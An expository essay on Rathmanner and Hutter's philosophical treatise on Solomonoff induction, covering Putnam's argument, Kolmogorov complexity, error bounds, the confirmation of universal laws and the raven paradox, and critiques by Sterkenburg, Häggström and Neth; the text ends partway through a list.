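# Solomonoff Induction as Ideal Prediction: Rathmanner and Hutter's "A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction"

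## The problem of induction and Solomonoff's predictor, to 2007

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations so far as a possible explanation, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published the method in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), two computer scientists at the Australian National University, argued in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it "solves the problem of inductive inference", in much the sense in which classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. They wrote for readers without the technical background, and most of their treatise explains the ideas that the claim rests on.

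### Hume's circle and Bayes' rule

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when we infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what could justify that step. The argument that induction has worked before and so will work again is itself an induction, so it is circular. Adding a principle that nature is uniform, so that the future resembles the past, doesn't help, because the only evidence for the principle is past uniformity. Hume didn't conclude that people should stop making inductions, and he thought they couldn't. Anyone who has often found flame and heat together, he argued, will expect heat from the next flame.

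Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, accept that an inductive defence of induction is circular. They infer that a defence has to be a deductive one, in the form of a theorem that states its assumptions and shows how well some method performs.

The theorems in question concern Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability (its weight before any data), and updates by Bayes' rule:

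new weight = old weight × probability the hypothesis gave to the observation ÷ total probability of the observation

The total in the denominator is the average of what the hypotheses predicted, each counted by its weight. This average, the Bayesian mixture, is also the predictor. Take three hypotheses about a string of bits, with weights chosen purely for illustration:

| | Prior | After 1 | After 11 | After ten 1s |
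|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always 1" | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.997 |
| "Fair coin" | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.003 |
| "1 and 0 alternate" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.998 |

Using the mixture does not require choosing a single hypothesis. The mixture also has a property called dominance, on which nearly everything later depends. The probability it gives to any string is at least the weight of each hypothesis times the probability that hypothesis gives to the string. Here "always 1" has weight 0.2, so the mixture gives any run of 1s a probability of at least 0.2, however long the run.

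Bayes' rule does not specify which hypotheses to include or what weights to start from. Many philosophers think no further principle settles these choices. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses the term "Bayesian establishment view" for the position that an inductive inference is only as good as its prior, and that every prior suits some circumstances and fails in others. Solomonoff instead proposed a single prior for all purposes.

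### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of induction. The argument looks fatal to any universal method of induction. Putnam required such a method to eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every sequence that some program can print. He also required the method itself to be computable, because otherwise it would hardly count as a method.

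No predictor meets both demands. Any computable predictor gives at least one of the two possible first bits a probability of 0.5 or less. We can start a sequence with that bit, feed it back to the predictor, and choose every later bit the same way. The resulting sequence is computable, because the predictor is computable and the rule for picking bits is mechanical. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.5.

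The sequence can be simple. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for repeated trials, gives probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to another 1 after s ones in n trials. If Putnam's recipe picks 0 whenever 0 and 1 are equally probable, applying it to Laplace's rule produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. The pattern is obvious, but the rule's predictions never reflect it.

A mixture can meet Putnam's first demand. The computable measures (probability distributions over sequences, with values that an algorithm can calculate to any accuracy) are countable, so each can have a positive weight, and the mixture over all of them converges on every computable sequence. Putnam's argument therefore implies that this mixture is not computable. Solomonoff described it in 1964 and noted that it could not be computed. He also sketched a different construction, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin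 made rigorous around 1970. For a while, it seemed to offer a way around this problem.

### Programs as explanations

The construction starts from a reference machine, U, which is a universal Turing machine: an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. A string is simple if a short program prints it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on U and halts. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a string of a thousand random digits has high complexity because the program has to contain the digits.

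No algorithm computes K. If one did, a program far shorter than a billion bits could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

Now feed U a program made of coin flips. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. The machine reads its program bit by bit, never erases what it has printed, and need not halt. Any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(-n), so

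M(x) = sum of 2^(-length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal here if cutting bits off its end would stop it from printing x. Without that condition, the sum would count the same program again with every possible string of useless bits added. If only three minimal programs printed x, one 3 bits long and two 5 bits long, then M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. The predicted probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x).

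Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis has weight 2^(-K), where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis. These weights add up to at most 1, provided no complete program is the beginning of another. This follows from Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* by matching each program of n bits to an interval of length 2^(-n) between 0 and 1. The intervals don't overlap, so their total length can't exceed 1. Rathmanner and Hutter see Epicurus's principle in the mixture because it keeps every explanation consistent with the data, and Occam's razor because it gives simpler explanations more weight.

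Rathmanner and Hutter write that the shortest program dominates the sum, so that M(x) is roughly 2^(-K(x)). This is false in general. For example, one short program prints zeros forever, so M of a run of n zeros stays above a fixed value however large n gets. But a program that prints exactly n zeros and halts has to encode n, so K grows without limit and 2^(-K) shrinks towards zero. Using the shortest program whose output begins with x, which need not halt, fixes this example but not the general claim. Leike and Hutter note that 2^(-length) for that program is always a lower bound on M(x). Citing a 1983 result by Péter Gács, they add that the matching upper bound fails in general, even up to a constant factor, because many longer programs can together outweigh the shortest one. The error bounds below do not depend on Rathmanner and Hutter's claim.

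### Missing probability, and why the way round fails

M is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print x and then run for ever without printing anything more. These programs contribute to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). A function that can fall short in this way is called a semimeasure. No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop printing, so we can't just remove them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two interpretations of the missing probability, as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect in the predictor. Sterkenburg finds the first interpretation awkward, since an ending could be coded into the sequence like any other observation. Rescaling M at each step to remove the shortfall gives the normalized prior.

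Levin accepted the leak of probability because an algorithm can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, while no algorithm can list all the computable measures and nothing else. The semimeasures form a somewhat larger class. "Lower semicomputable" means that an algorithm can approach the value from below with estimates that never fall, though there may be no way to tell how far the current estimate is from the value. M can be approximated this way by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(-length) whenever one is seen to print x. M is therefore a member of the class, and it also dominates every member. Putnam had shown that no computable measure can dominate all computable measures, but universality and membership seemed to be compatible at this slightly weaker level of computability.

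Sterkenburg argues, in his chapter of March 2026, that they do not. The weaker computability belongs to M, whereas a predictor needs the ratio M(xa)/M(x). Both parts of a ratio can rise while the ratio itself goes up and down. He proves that the ratio is not lower semicomputable, by a variation on Putnam's recipe:

1. Suppose it were. Consider longer and longer runs of 1s, and compute from below the probability that another 1 follows.
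2. At some length the estimate passes 0.5. It must, because the all-1s sequence is computable and the predictor converges on it. Write a 0 at that point.
3. Go back to writing 1s until the estimate passes 0.5 again, write another 0, and repeat for ever.

The sequence is computable, so the predictor should converge on it. But infinitely often the predictor gives more than half its probability to the wrong bit. That is a contradiction, so the supposition was false. (Sterkenburg credits the first proof of the result to another 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter.)

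An algorithm can only produce estimates of the prediction that eventually converge, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Allowing predictors that are computable in this weaker sense does not avoid Putnam's argument, which still applies if whoever builds the sequence has access to an oracle for the halting problem. In practice, anyone who wants a prediction must stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the predictor in use is computable, and some computable sequence defeats it.

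This seems right, and it matters for what Levin's step achieved. The theorems about M's accuracy still hold, because none of them requires M to be computable. But if M isn't computable, there is much less reason to prefer it to Solomonoff's simpler mixture over computable measures, which converges just as surely and loses no probability.

### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on U, and there are infinitely many universal machines. Because these machines can simulate one another, the choice of U has a limited effect. If an interpreter of c bits lets U run programs written for another machine V, then K on U exceeds K on V by at most c bits, and M on U is at least 2^(-c) times M on V. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state more generally that all semimeasures maximal in Levin's class are equal up to a constant factor.

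The constant factor can be large. With a 100-bit interpreter it is 2^100, or about 10^30. Any string, however complicated, also has a complexity of 1 bit on some universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and ask for a "natural" one, roughly a machine with a short interpreter on some machine that everybody accepts. They admit that no such agreement exists and that choosing the most natural machine as the standard is circular.

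They add that the choice of U matters only for short sequences, since predictions become independent of it as data accumulate. That holds with probability one when a computable measure generates the data, but not on every sequence. According to Sterkenburg, for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### How many errors

The main argument for M is a short calculation. Suppose the true sequence is computable and has weight w in the mixture. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that M gives to each correct symbol just before it appears.

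1. The product of the first n of these is the probability that the mixture gives to the first n symbols as a whole.
2. By dominance, that product never falls below w.
3. Taking minus the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the total of −ln p over the first n symbols is at most ln(1/w).
4. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most −ln p. So the total of 1 − p is at most ln(1/w) as well.

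Since n was arbitrary, the limit holds for the whole infinite sequence. In the table above, "always 1" has weight 0.2, so if the bits are all 1s, the probabilities the mixture assigns to wrong bits add up to at most ln 5, or about 1.61. The actual total is about 1.35. For a sequence with weight 2^(-100), the limit is 100 ln 2, or about 69, so the predictor can give the correct symbol a probability below one half at most 138 times. With M, any probability not assigned to a next symbol also counts as error, and the limit becomes K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is the complexity of the sequence. Switching to a reference machine that needs a 100-bit interpreter to run the original machine's programs can raise the limit by about 69.

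A specialized predictor can still do better than Solomonoff's on the sequences it is built for. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that only prints zeros, which has no loss on the all-zeros sequence, while every version of Solomonoff's predictor has some.

In 1978 Solomonoff published a stronger result, for data that involve chance. It assumes that a computable measure μ generates the sequence. The expected sum, over all time, of the squared differences between M's and μ's probabilities for each possible next symbol is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. If μ is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, M's probability for heads tends to 0.7 with probability one, and no predictor could do better.

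The guarantee requires μ to be computable, and therefore among the hypotheses. Later work on idealized agents calls this assumption realizability. Rathmanner and Hutter call it very weak, arguing that every known physical system is computable given a source of randomness. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an inductive assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. Part of the guarantee holds without it, since on any sequence M's cumulative −ln p exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most a constant. For example, Laplace's rule predicts a coin with an incomputable bias well, and M does almost as well.

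Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved in November 2026, however, that the assumption matters elsewhere. They considered sequences in which every bit appears twice, as in 00110011, with the first bit of each pair arbitrary. The second bit of each pair is perfectly predictable, and M's error on those bits does tend to zero, but for some such sequences the errors add up to infinity. Those sequences must be incomputable, or the K ln 2 limit would apply. The limit therefore need not hold for the predictable bits of an incomputable sequence, even when the rule that determines them is simple.

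These bounds do not require the future to resemble the past. A sequence may run smoothly for a million steps and then change completely, as long as the whole sequence is computable. The change makes K larger, which weakens the guarantee. When the past and future share structure, a separate bound on future errors shows that past data helps prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a complicated image of about a million bits, repeated forever. Before the predictor sees any data, the bound on its total error is about 693,000. After it has seen the image once, the bound on its remaining error drops to a small constant, because the rest of the sequence only repeats the image.

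### Hutter's 2007 paper

Most of this mathematics already existed when Hutter argued, in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), that it also settled philosophical questions. He argues that the weights 2^(-K) are essentially the best available, because no other prior that a short program can compute improves the error bound by more than an additive constant. He also shows, by a counting argument, that a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable in most environments.

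Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. If each wrong decision has a loss between 0 and 1, the square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true measure by at most the square root of 2 ln(1/w). With w = 2^(-100), the mixture's expected loss is at most about 12,500 when the informed predictor's is 10,000, and at most about 1,024,000 when the informed predictor's is a million.

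The rest of the paper concerns confirmation, in which evidence raises a hypothesis's probability. Laplace's rule comes from a uniform prior over the proportion of ravens that are black. Under that prior, the hypothesis that all ravens are black has probability zero, and it stays at zero however many black ravens are observed. Hutter's prior gives the hypothesis a positive weight. His paper is dense, and the 2011 treatise expands on it.

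## The 2011 treatise: confirming universal laws, and its claim to have solved induction

Hutter's 2007 paper assigned a positive prior probability to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. In 2011, Rathmanner and Hutter made this result part of a longer argument that starts with the purpose of induction and concludes that Solomonoff's predictor is the right way to do it.

### The argument

Rathmanner and Hutter begin by reducing induction to prediction. They hold that science exists to support good decisions, which depend on what will happen next. They therefore treat every inductive task as predicting the next term of a sequence. In classification, the sequence lists each known object followed by its class, then the new object, and the next term is the new object's class. Curve fitting works the same way, with inputs and outputs in place of objects and classes. Prediction doesn't require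 identifying which theory is true, so anyone who wants science to explain as well as forecast may object to this first step.

The next claim is that rational degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. One familiar argument is that someone whose beliefs break the axioms will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Rathmanner and Hutter put little weight on this argument, because bets don't always reveal beliefs (a poker player may bet high on a weak hand). They prefer a theorem that the American physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox assumed that a degree of belief is a real number, that belief in a statement determines belief in its negation, and that belief in "B and C" depends only on belief in B and belief in C given B. With some smoothness conditions, these assumptions imply the usual rules of probability.

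The prior still has to be chosen. Epicurus's principle is to keep every theory that fits the data, but giving them all equal weight would be useless. If a watch shows one o'clock, it could also be three o'clock with the watch two hours slow. Someone who gave all such explanations equal weight would learn nothing about the time from the watch.

Equal weighting is ambiguous too. Suppose we draw 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white balls, putting each one back. If every possible number of black draws is equally probable, we get Laplace's rule. If every possible sequence of draws is equally probable, we learn nothing from the draws, and after 999 black balls the chance of another is still one half.

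Occam's razor gives hypotheses unequal weights, but Rathmanner and Hutter think they can derive it from indifference. Suppose a program of at most 20 bits generates the world, and every 20-bit string has the same weight. A 5-bit program then receives 1/32 of the total weight, because it begins 2^15 of these strings, with the remaining 15 bits as padding. A 10-bit program receives 1/1,024. They call this a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor", but it still depends on choosing what to be indifferent about, as with the urn, and on the reference machine, which determines which strings stand for which worlds.

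### Laplace's rule and the zero prior

Their test case is "all ravens are black". Let θ be the proportion of ravens that are black, and suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. The probability of n black ravens in a row is then the average of θⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the value for n + 1 ravens by the value for n gives Laplace's rule, under which the next raven is black with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2).

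Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took the Earth to be about 5,000 years old, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. He added that anyone who knows what causes sunrises should be far more confident of seeing one tomorrow. Critics ignored this and replied that, by the same reasoning, a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old has an 81/82 chance.

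The rule works well for finite predictions. After n black ravens, the probability that the next k are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). (The treatise has n/(n + k), a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next ten are all black is about 99%. But this probability falls towards zero as k grows, so in an unlimited population the law that all ravens are black has probability zero. Treating the law as the hypothesis θ = 1 doesn't help, because a uniform prior gives any single point probability zero, and updating by Bayes' rule leaves it at zero.

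One response is to settle for near-laws such as "more than 99% of ravens are black", which has a probability of 99.996% under the same prior after 1,000 black ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter find this unsatisfactory. We would have to ban "all ravens are black" from the language or leave it meaningless, and giving it probability zero amounts to being certain that exceptions exist.

The alternative is to give the law its own prior weight, for example by putting half the prior on θ = 1 and spreading the other half evenly. The law's probability after n black ravens is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one raven and about 99% after 100. A single non-black raven reduces this probability to zero, and from then on the predictions are the same as Laplace's.

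A short calculation shows why this works. Under Laplace's rule the chance that the next raven is not black is 1/(n + 2), and with half the prior on the law it is 1/(n + 2)². The probability of an endless run of black ravens is the product of the chances of black at each step:

- Laplace's rule: (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/4)… = 0
- Half the prior on the law: (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2

The second product equals the law's initial weight. Any predictor gives the law a positive probability only if the errors it makes on an endless run of black ravens add up to a finite total, as M's do.

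But we need a reason to favour this law, since we could also put weight on "no ravens are black" or "exactly half are", and a proportion of 1/π doesn't seem unreasonable either. We can't put positive weight on every value of θ, because there are uncountably many and the weights must add up to 1.

### Maher and Hintikka

The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 2004 that the axioms of probability are enough to capture the logic of confirmation. He defined evidence as confirming a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, given what we already know. As Rathmanner and Hutter report, his model also gives universal laws probability zero in an infinite population, so he turned to finite populations, where any sample of black ravens confirms the law that all ravens are black.

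They reply that it confirms the law far too little. If there are a million ravens and we have seen 1,000, all of them black, the model gives the law a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%.

This figure depends heavily on two numbers they chose. In Maher's formula, after i black ravens the next is black with probability (i + λγ)/(i + λ). Here γ is the initial probability that a raven is black, and a larger λ makes that opinion slower to change. They set λ = 2 and γ = 0.5, which is Laplace's rule again. Other values give very different results for the same million ravens:

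| λ | γ | Law's probability at the start | After 1,000 black ravens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 76% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24% | 71% |

Rathmanner and Hutter say any continuous prior with "reasonable parameter values" has the same problem. But the last row describes someone who thinks ravens are probably either nearly all black or nearly all not black, which seems reasonable for a species of bird. Their objection is stronger for large populations. If there are N ravens and the n observed so far are all black, the law's probability is roughly (n/N) raised to the power λ(1 − γ), which tends to zero as N grows unless γ is 1.

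Rathmanner and Hutter also conclude that we must reject Maher's definition of confirmation. That doesn't follow, because they use the same definition themselves, and the problem in their example comes from the prior. The example does show that the axioms alone don't determine how far 1,000 black ravens should convince us.

Other priors can also give laws a positive probability. In 1966 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published a family of inductive logics that did so even in infinite populations. Hintikka put prior weight on statements about which kinds of thing exist. With the two properties "raven" and "black" there are four kinds, and "all ravens are black" is true if the kind "non-black raven" is empty. As observations accumulate, the probability that only the observed kinds exist tends to 1. One parameter controls how much evidence this takes. Rathmanner and Hutter do not cite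 Hintikka, and their remark that confirming the raven law in infinite populations is "quite unique" needs qualifying. But his systems require a fixed list of kinds and ignore the order of observations, while Solomonoff's predictor has neither restriction.

### What Solomonoff's prior adds

Rathmanner and Hutter answer the question of which laws to favour by giving positive weight to every computable hypothesis. There are only countably many, so the weights can add up to 1 or less. The values of θ that get positive weight are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/π and every other value that an algorithm can calculate to any accuracy. The simplest values get the most weight.

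Suppose a record covers only ravens and has a 1 for each black one. The probability that M gives to a run of n ones can only fall as n grows, but by dominance it never drops below the weight of the hypothesis "always 1", so it approaches some positive number c. After n black ravens, the probability that all later ones are black is c divided by M's probability for the run of n, and this ratio tends to 1 as n grows.

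For records that include other objects, they use a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It implies here that M's probabilities converge to those of the true computable process for every event, including events about the whole infinite future. If the process never produces a non-black raven, the true probability that none will ever appear is 1, so with probability one, the probability M gives to this statement also tends to 1. The observations need not be independent, and the process may change over time.

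In *Artificial intelligence and Solomonoff induction*, a critical review of the treatise, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2013) objected that this has little to do with Solomonoff. In any Bayesian model of an infinite sequence of observations, if no counterexample ever appears, the probability that none ever will tends to 1, except in a set of cases to which the model gives probability zero. He is right, but the exception matters. Laplace's prior gives probability zero to an endless run of black ravens, so under that prior the general result doesn't cover the very case we care about. The advantage of M is that it is a single prior that works for every computable process.

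Häggström also pointed out that "all ravens are black" differs from "all ravens in our record are black". A white raven that nobody ever sees would make the first false but leave the second true. Rathmanner and Hutter connect the two only for independent draws from a population with fixed proportions. Their best answer is that a hypothesis about observations may be more appropriate, since it refers only to things we can observe. The theorem is about the limit, and it allows the law's probability to fall after some observations of black ravens.

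The same prior deals with a standard puzzle about whether old evidence can support a theory invented to explain it. Rathmanner and Hutter give the new theory the weight 2^(-K) it would have had from the start, and then update on all the evidence, old and new. A theory that merely contains a copy of the data is at least as complex as the data, so it starts with very little weight.

### In what sense "solved"?

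Rathmanner and Hutter compare induction with classical logic, which provides rules for reasoning from axioms but not the axioms themselves. In their comparison, a prior corresponds to the axioms, and Solomonoff's prior to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, in which mathematicians can formulate practically all of mathematics. On this reading, what they call a solution to induction may rest on assumptions, provided that they are few and general.

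Rathmanner and Hutter make a stronger claim when they call the predictor optimal. Häggström found it hard to see how a procedure could be both optimal and impossible to carry out. If impossible procedures are allowed, he wrote, asking an infallible oracle is better. He suggested calling M an upper bound on performance, and objected that they never discuss how close real predictors can get to this bound.

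One answer is that M is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other predictor can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. The oracle is not a counterexample, because it doesn't work from past observations alone. But the treatise states this property for Bayesian mixtures in general, so it doesn't give a reason to prefer Solomonoff's weights.

Häggström saw an outright contradiction in assuming that the world is computable while imagining an incomputable predictor in it. There is no contradiction if the predictor observes the world from outside, and the theorems require nothing more, but nothing inside a computable world could be that predictor. In a brief reply, which Häggström posted under the review, Hutter referred him to his own book and technical papers and said he would be interested to hear of any theory that better withstood comparable scrutiny.

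### Simplicity or computability?

Solomonoff's predictor favours simple explanations, and it provably converges on the truth in any computable environment. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argued that these two facts do not show that favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

He relied on a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. It shows that the versions of M, one for each universal machine, are the same set of predictors as the Bayesian mixtures over Levin's class of semimeasures, with any positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below. Favouring short programs is therefore equivalent to giving some weight to every hypothesis in the class. Any Bayesian mixture converges on the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses, however it distributes the weights. Even a mixture with half its weight on one absurdly complicated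 hypothesis would converge, and it would still be Solomonoff's predictor on some machine. In Sterkenburg's words, "We got out what we put in". The convergence depends on assuming that the truth is in Levin's class, which means that the world is computable in a weak sense.

Sterkenburg added a related point in his 2026 chapter. The definition of M uses fair coin flips, which is why shorter programs count for more. But many other computable sources of random input, such as a biased coin, give the same set of predictors if we adjust the choice of machine. The link between high probability and short description is therefore one of several ways to describe these predictors.

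Rathmanner and Hutter could best reply that the weights affect how soon the predictor learns, even if they don't affect whether it learns, because the upper bound on M's total error is proportional to the complexity of the true environment. I think this is correct, but it shows only that a predictor that favors simple worlds learns quickly in them, and it leaves open whether our world is simple.

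Sterkenburg himself offered a more promising defence in 2016. We might apply the restriction to our prediction methods instead of to the world, since any method we can design must be computable in some sense. M would then predict about as well as any method we could have. The weakness of this defence is that M's own predictions are not lower semicomputable, as Leike and Hutter had shown in 2015, so M is not one of the methods it is supposed to match.

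### Convergence against approximation

Rathmanner and Hutter reply to both of the best-known objections to M. One is that M depends on the choice of reference machine. They reply that versions of M based on different machines converge in their predictions as data accumulate. They add that we can put everything we already know, even all of science, at the start of the sequence, so in practice the sequence is never short.

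But this convergence holds only for machines chosen in advance. If we fix the data first, however long, and then choose a machine, we can get almost any prediction we like for what comes next. Solomonoff long regarded this dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff later accepted the choice as an unavoidable, subjective part of the prior.

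Rathmanner and Hutter answer the objection that nobody can compute M by calling it a "gold standard", Solomonoff's phrase. They compare it to a perfect chess player, who would search every line of play to the end of the game. No computer can do this, yet the ideal guided the design of programs that beat the world champion. They argue that, in practice, an impossible calculation differs little from one that would take longer than anyone could wait. The comparison is imperfect because we can use computers to solve simple chess endgames exactly and check a program's rules of thumb against the answers, whereas no algorithm can determine in general how far an estimate of M is from the true value.

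In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argued that the two replies undermine each other. Versions of M converge because each gives positive probability to everything that the others do. But by Putnam's argument, a computable approximation cannot give positive probability to every computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, so nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

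Neth gives a simple example of how this can happen. One computable prior treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and another gives probability 1 to the sequence being all zeros. However many zeros have appeared, the first gives the next zero a probability of one half, and the second gives it 1. Neither is a serious approximation to M, but a better one would also rule out some possibilities. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

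If we admitted only approximations that rule out the same things, they would converge, but only because they all assumed that certain computable patterns never occur. Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender might instead say that M represents our real beliefs and the approximation is just a tool for calculating them. Neth answers that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what it would mean for such an agent to adopt M.

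This seems to me the most serious objection. Rathmanner and Hutter can keep the gold standard as a guide to research, since an approximation may be useful without being universal, but they can't use M's convergence to show that an actual system's predictions are objective.

Its usefulness as a guide is disputed. Sterkenburg notes that researchers trying to understand deep learning have recently returned to Solomonoff induction, but he doubts that they can learn much from it. On his account, M is reliable because it dominates every computable measure, which no algorithm that we can run does. He finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds to this explanation.

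The best evidence on the other side is practical. Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting, a compression method that efficiently computes a mixture over a very large class of predictors, each using only a limited number of recent symbols. It gives simpler predictors more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does. Other researchers used ordinary compression programs to estimate how much information two objects share, and reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA. Both methods use the idea that good compression reveals structure, and both work without a universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter describe existing approximations to M as either infeasible or "fairly crude or limited".

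## The 2015 result: a black raven can count against "all ravens are black"

Under Solomonoff's prior, belief in the law that all ravens are black tends to 1 as long as no counterexample appears. But Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that observing some black ravens makes the law less probable, even though intuitively each one should make it a little more probable. Their result bears on an old dispute about what counts as evidence for a generalization.

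### Hempel's paradox

The philosopher Carl Hempel set out the paradox in a 1945 article. It depends on two assumptions. The first, Nicod's criterion (after the French philosopher Jean Nicod), is that observing an F that is G confirms "all Fs are G". The second, the equivalence condition, is that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any logically equivalent one.

"All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", since each rules out non-black ravens and nothing else. A green apple is a non-black thing that is not a raven, so by Nicod's criterion it confirms "all non-black things are non-ravens". By the equivalence condition, it also confirms that all ravens are black, so we could gather evidence about the color of ravens without observing any.

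Hempel accepted this conclusion. Fitelson and Hawthorne explain in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* that Hempel thought it looks absurd only because we bring in other things we know. If we already know that an object is an apple, learning its colour tells us nothing about ravens. W. V. Quine instead restricted Nicod's criterion to natural kinds, which include ravens but not "non-black things".

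Most Bayesians accept the conclusion too, but argue that the apple's effect is too small to notice. Suppose one object in a million is a raven and half of all objects are not black, whether or not the law is true. Suppose also that if the law is false, half of all ravens are black. A randomly chosen object is then twice as likely to be a black raven if the law is true, so finding one doubles the odds that the law is true. Finding a non-black non-raven multiplies those odds by only 1.000001.

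This answer assumes that the law's truth makes no difference to how common ravens and non-black things are. Fitelson and Hawthorne report that Peter Vranas objected in 2004 that Bayesians had given no good reason for the assumption about non-black things. They also derive weaker conditions under which a black raven is better evidence for the law than a green apple. Those conditions can hold even when both observations count against the law.

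Karmon (2026) raises a different problem in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?* We see so many apples and other non-black non-ravens that their combined evidence is not negligible. With the numbers above, we would expect to see about 500,000 of them for each black raven, and together they multiply the odds by about 1.65, compared with 2 for the raven. An old woman who has never seen a raven could therefore have better evidence about their colour than her grandson who has, because she has seen many more non-black non-ravens.

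In their treatise, Rathmanner and Hutter favoured the standard answer, that black ravens confirm the law far more strongly than white socks do because ravens are so much rarer. They admitted that nobody had rigorously shown that any formal system gave this result, but reported a belief that Solomonoff induction might.

### A black raven that lowers belief

Leike and Hutter start with a prior built to violate Nicod's criterion. Nearly all its weight is on three possible records of what we will observe:

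| Record | Prior weight | Is the law true of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-black non-ravens forever | 0.50 | Yes |
| Black ravens forever | 0.25 | Yes |
| One black raven, then non-black ravens forever | 0.24 | No |

They then add M with weight ε (here 1%) so that every computable hypothesis keeps some probability. The result is Solomonoff's prior on some universal machine, by the 2013 theorem that Sterkenburg used in his argument about simplicity.

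Belief in the law starts at 75% or more. If the first object is a black raven, that rules out the record of non-black non-ravens, which supplied most of that belief. The two main records left are almost equally probable, and the law holds in only one of them. Even if all of M's 1% goes to records in which the law holds, belief falls to at most 0.26/0.49, or about 53%.

This machine is contrived, and a more natural one might not behave this way at the first raven. To show that the effect is general, Leike and Hutter sort all the programs that have printed the record so far into five classes, according to what they print next and whether they ever print a non-black raven:

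| Class | Next symbol | Non-black raven? | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Never | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| B | Wrong | Eventually | 0 to 0.01 |
| C | Right | Never | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| D | Right | Eventually | 0.24 to 0.25 |
| E | None, because the program has stopped printing | Never | 0 to 0.01 |

An observation eliminates A, B and E. Losing A or E lowers the law's probability, because those programs are consistent with it, while losing B raises it. The probability that the law is false is (B + D)/(A + B + C + D + E) before the observation and D/(C + D) after it. Comparing the two fractions shows that the observation disconfirms the law exactly when AD + DE is greater than BC, and confirms it exactly when AD + DE is smaller. In the example, AD is at least 0.12 and BC is at most 0.0026, so the observation disconfirms the law.

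### What happens on every machine

The general theorems concern a computable sequence of observations that never includes a non-black raven. At step t of such a sequence, Leike and Hutter establish the following, up to constant factors:

- A and B are each about 2^(-K(t)), where K(t) is the complexity of the number t. A program that follows the sequence and then departs from it at step t has to encode t.
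- C stays above a fixed positive value, since it always includes the programs that print the true sequence.
- D and E tend to zero.

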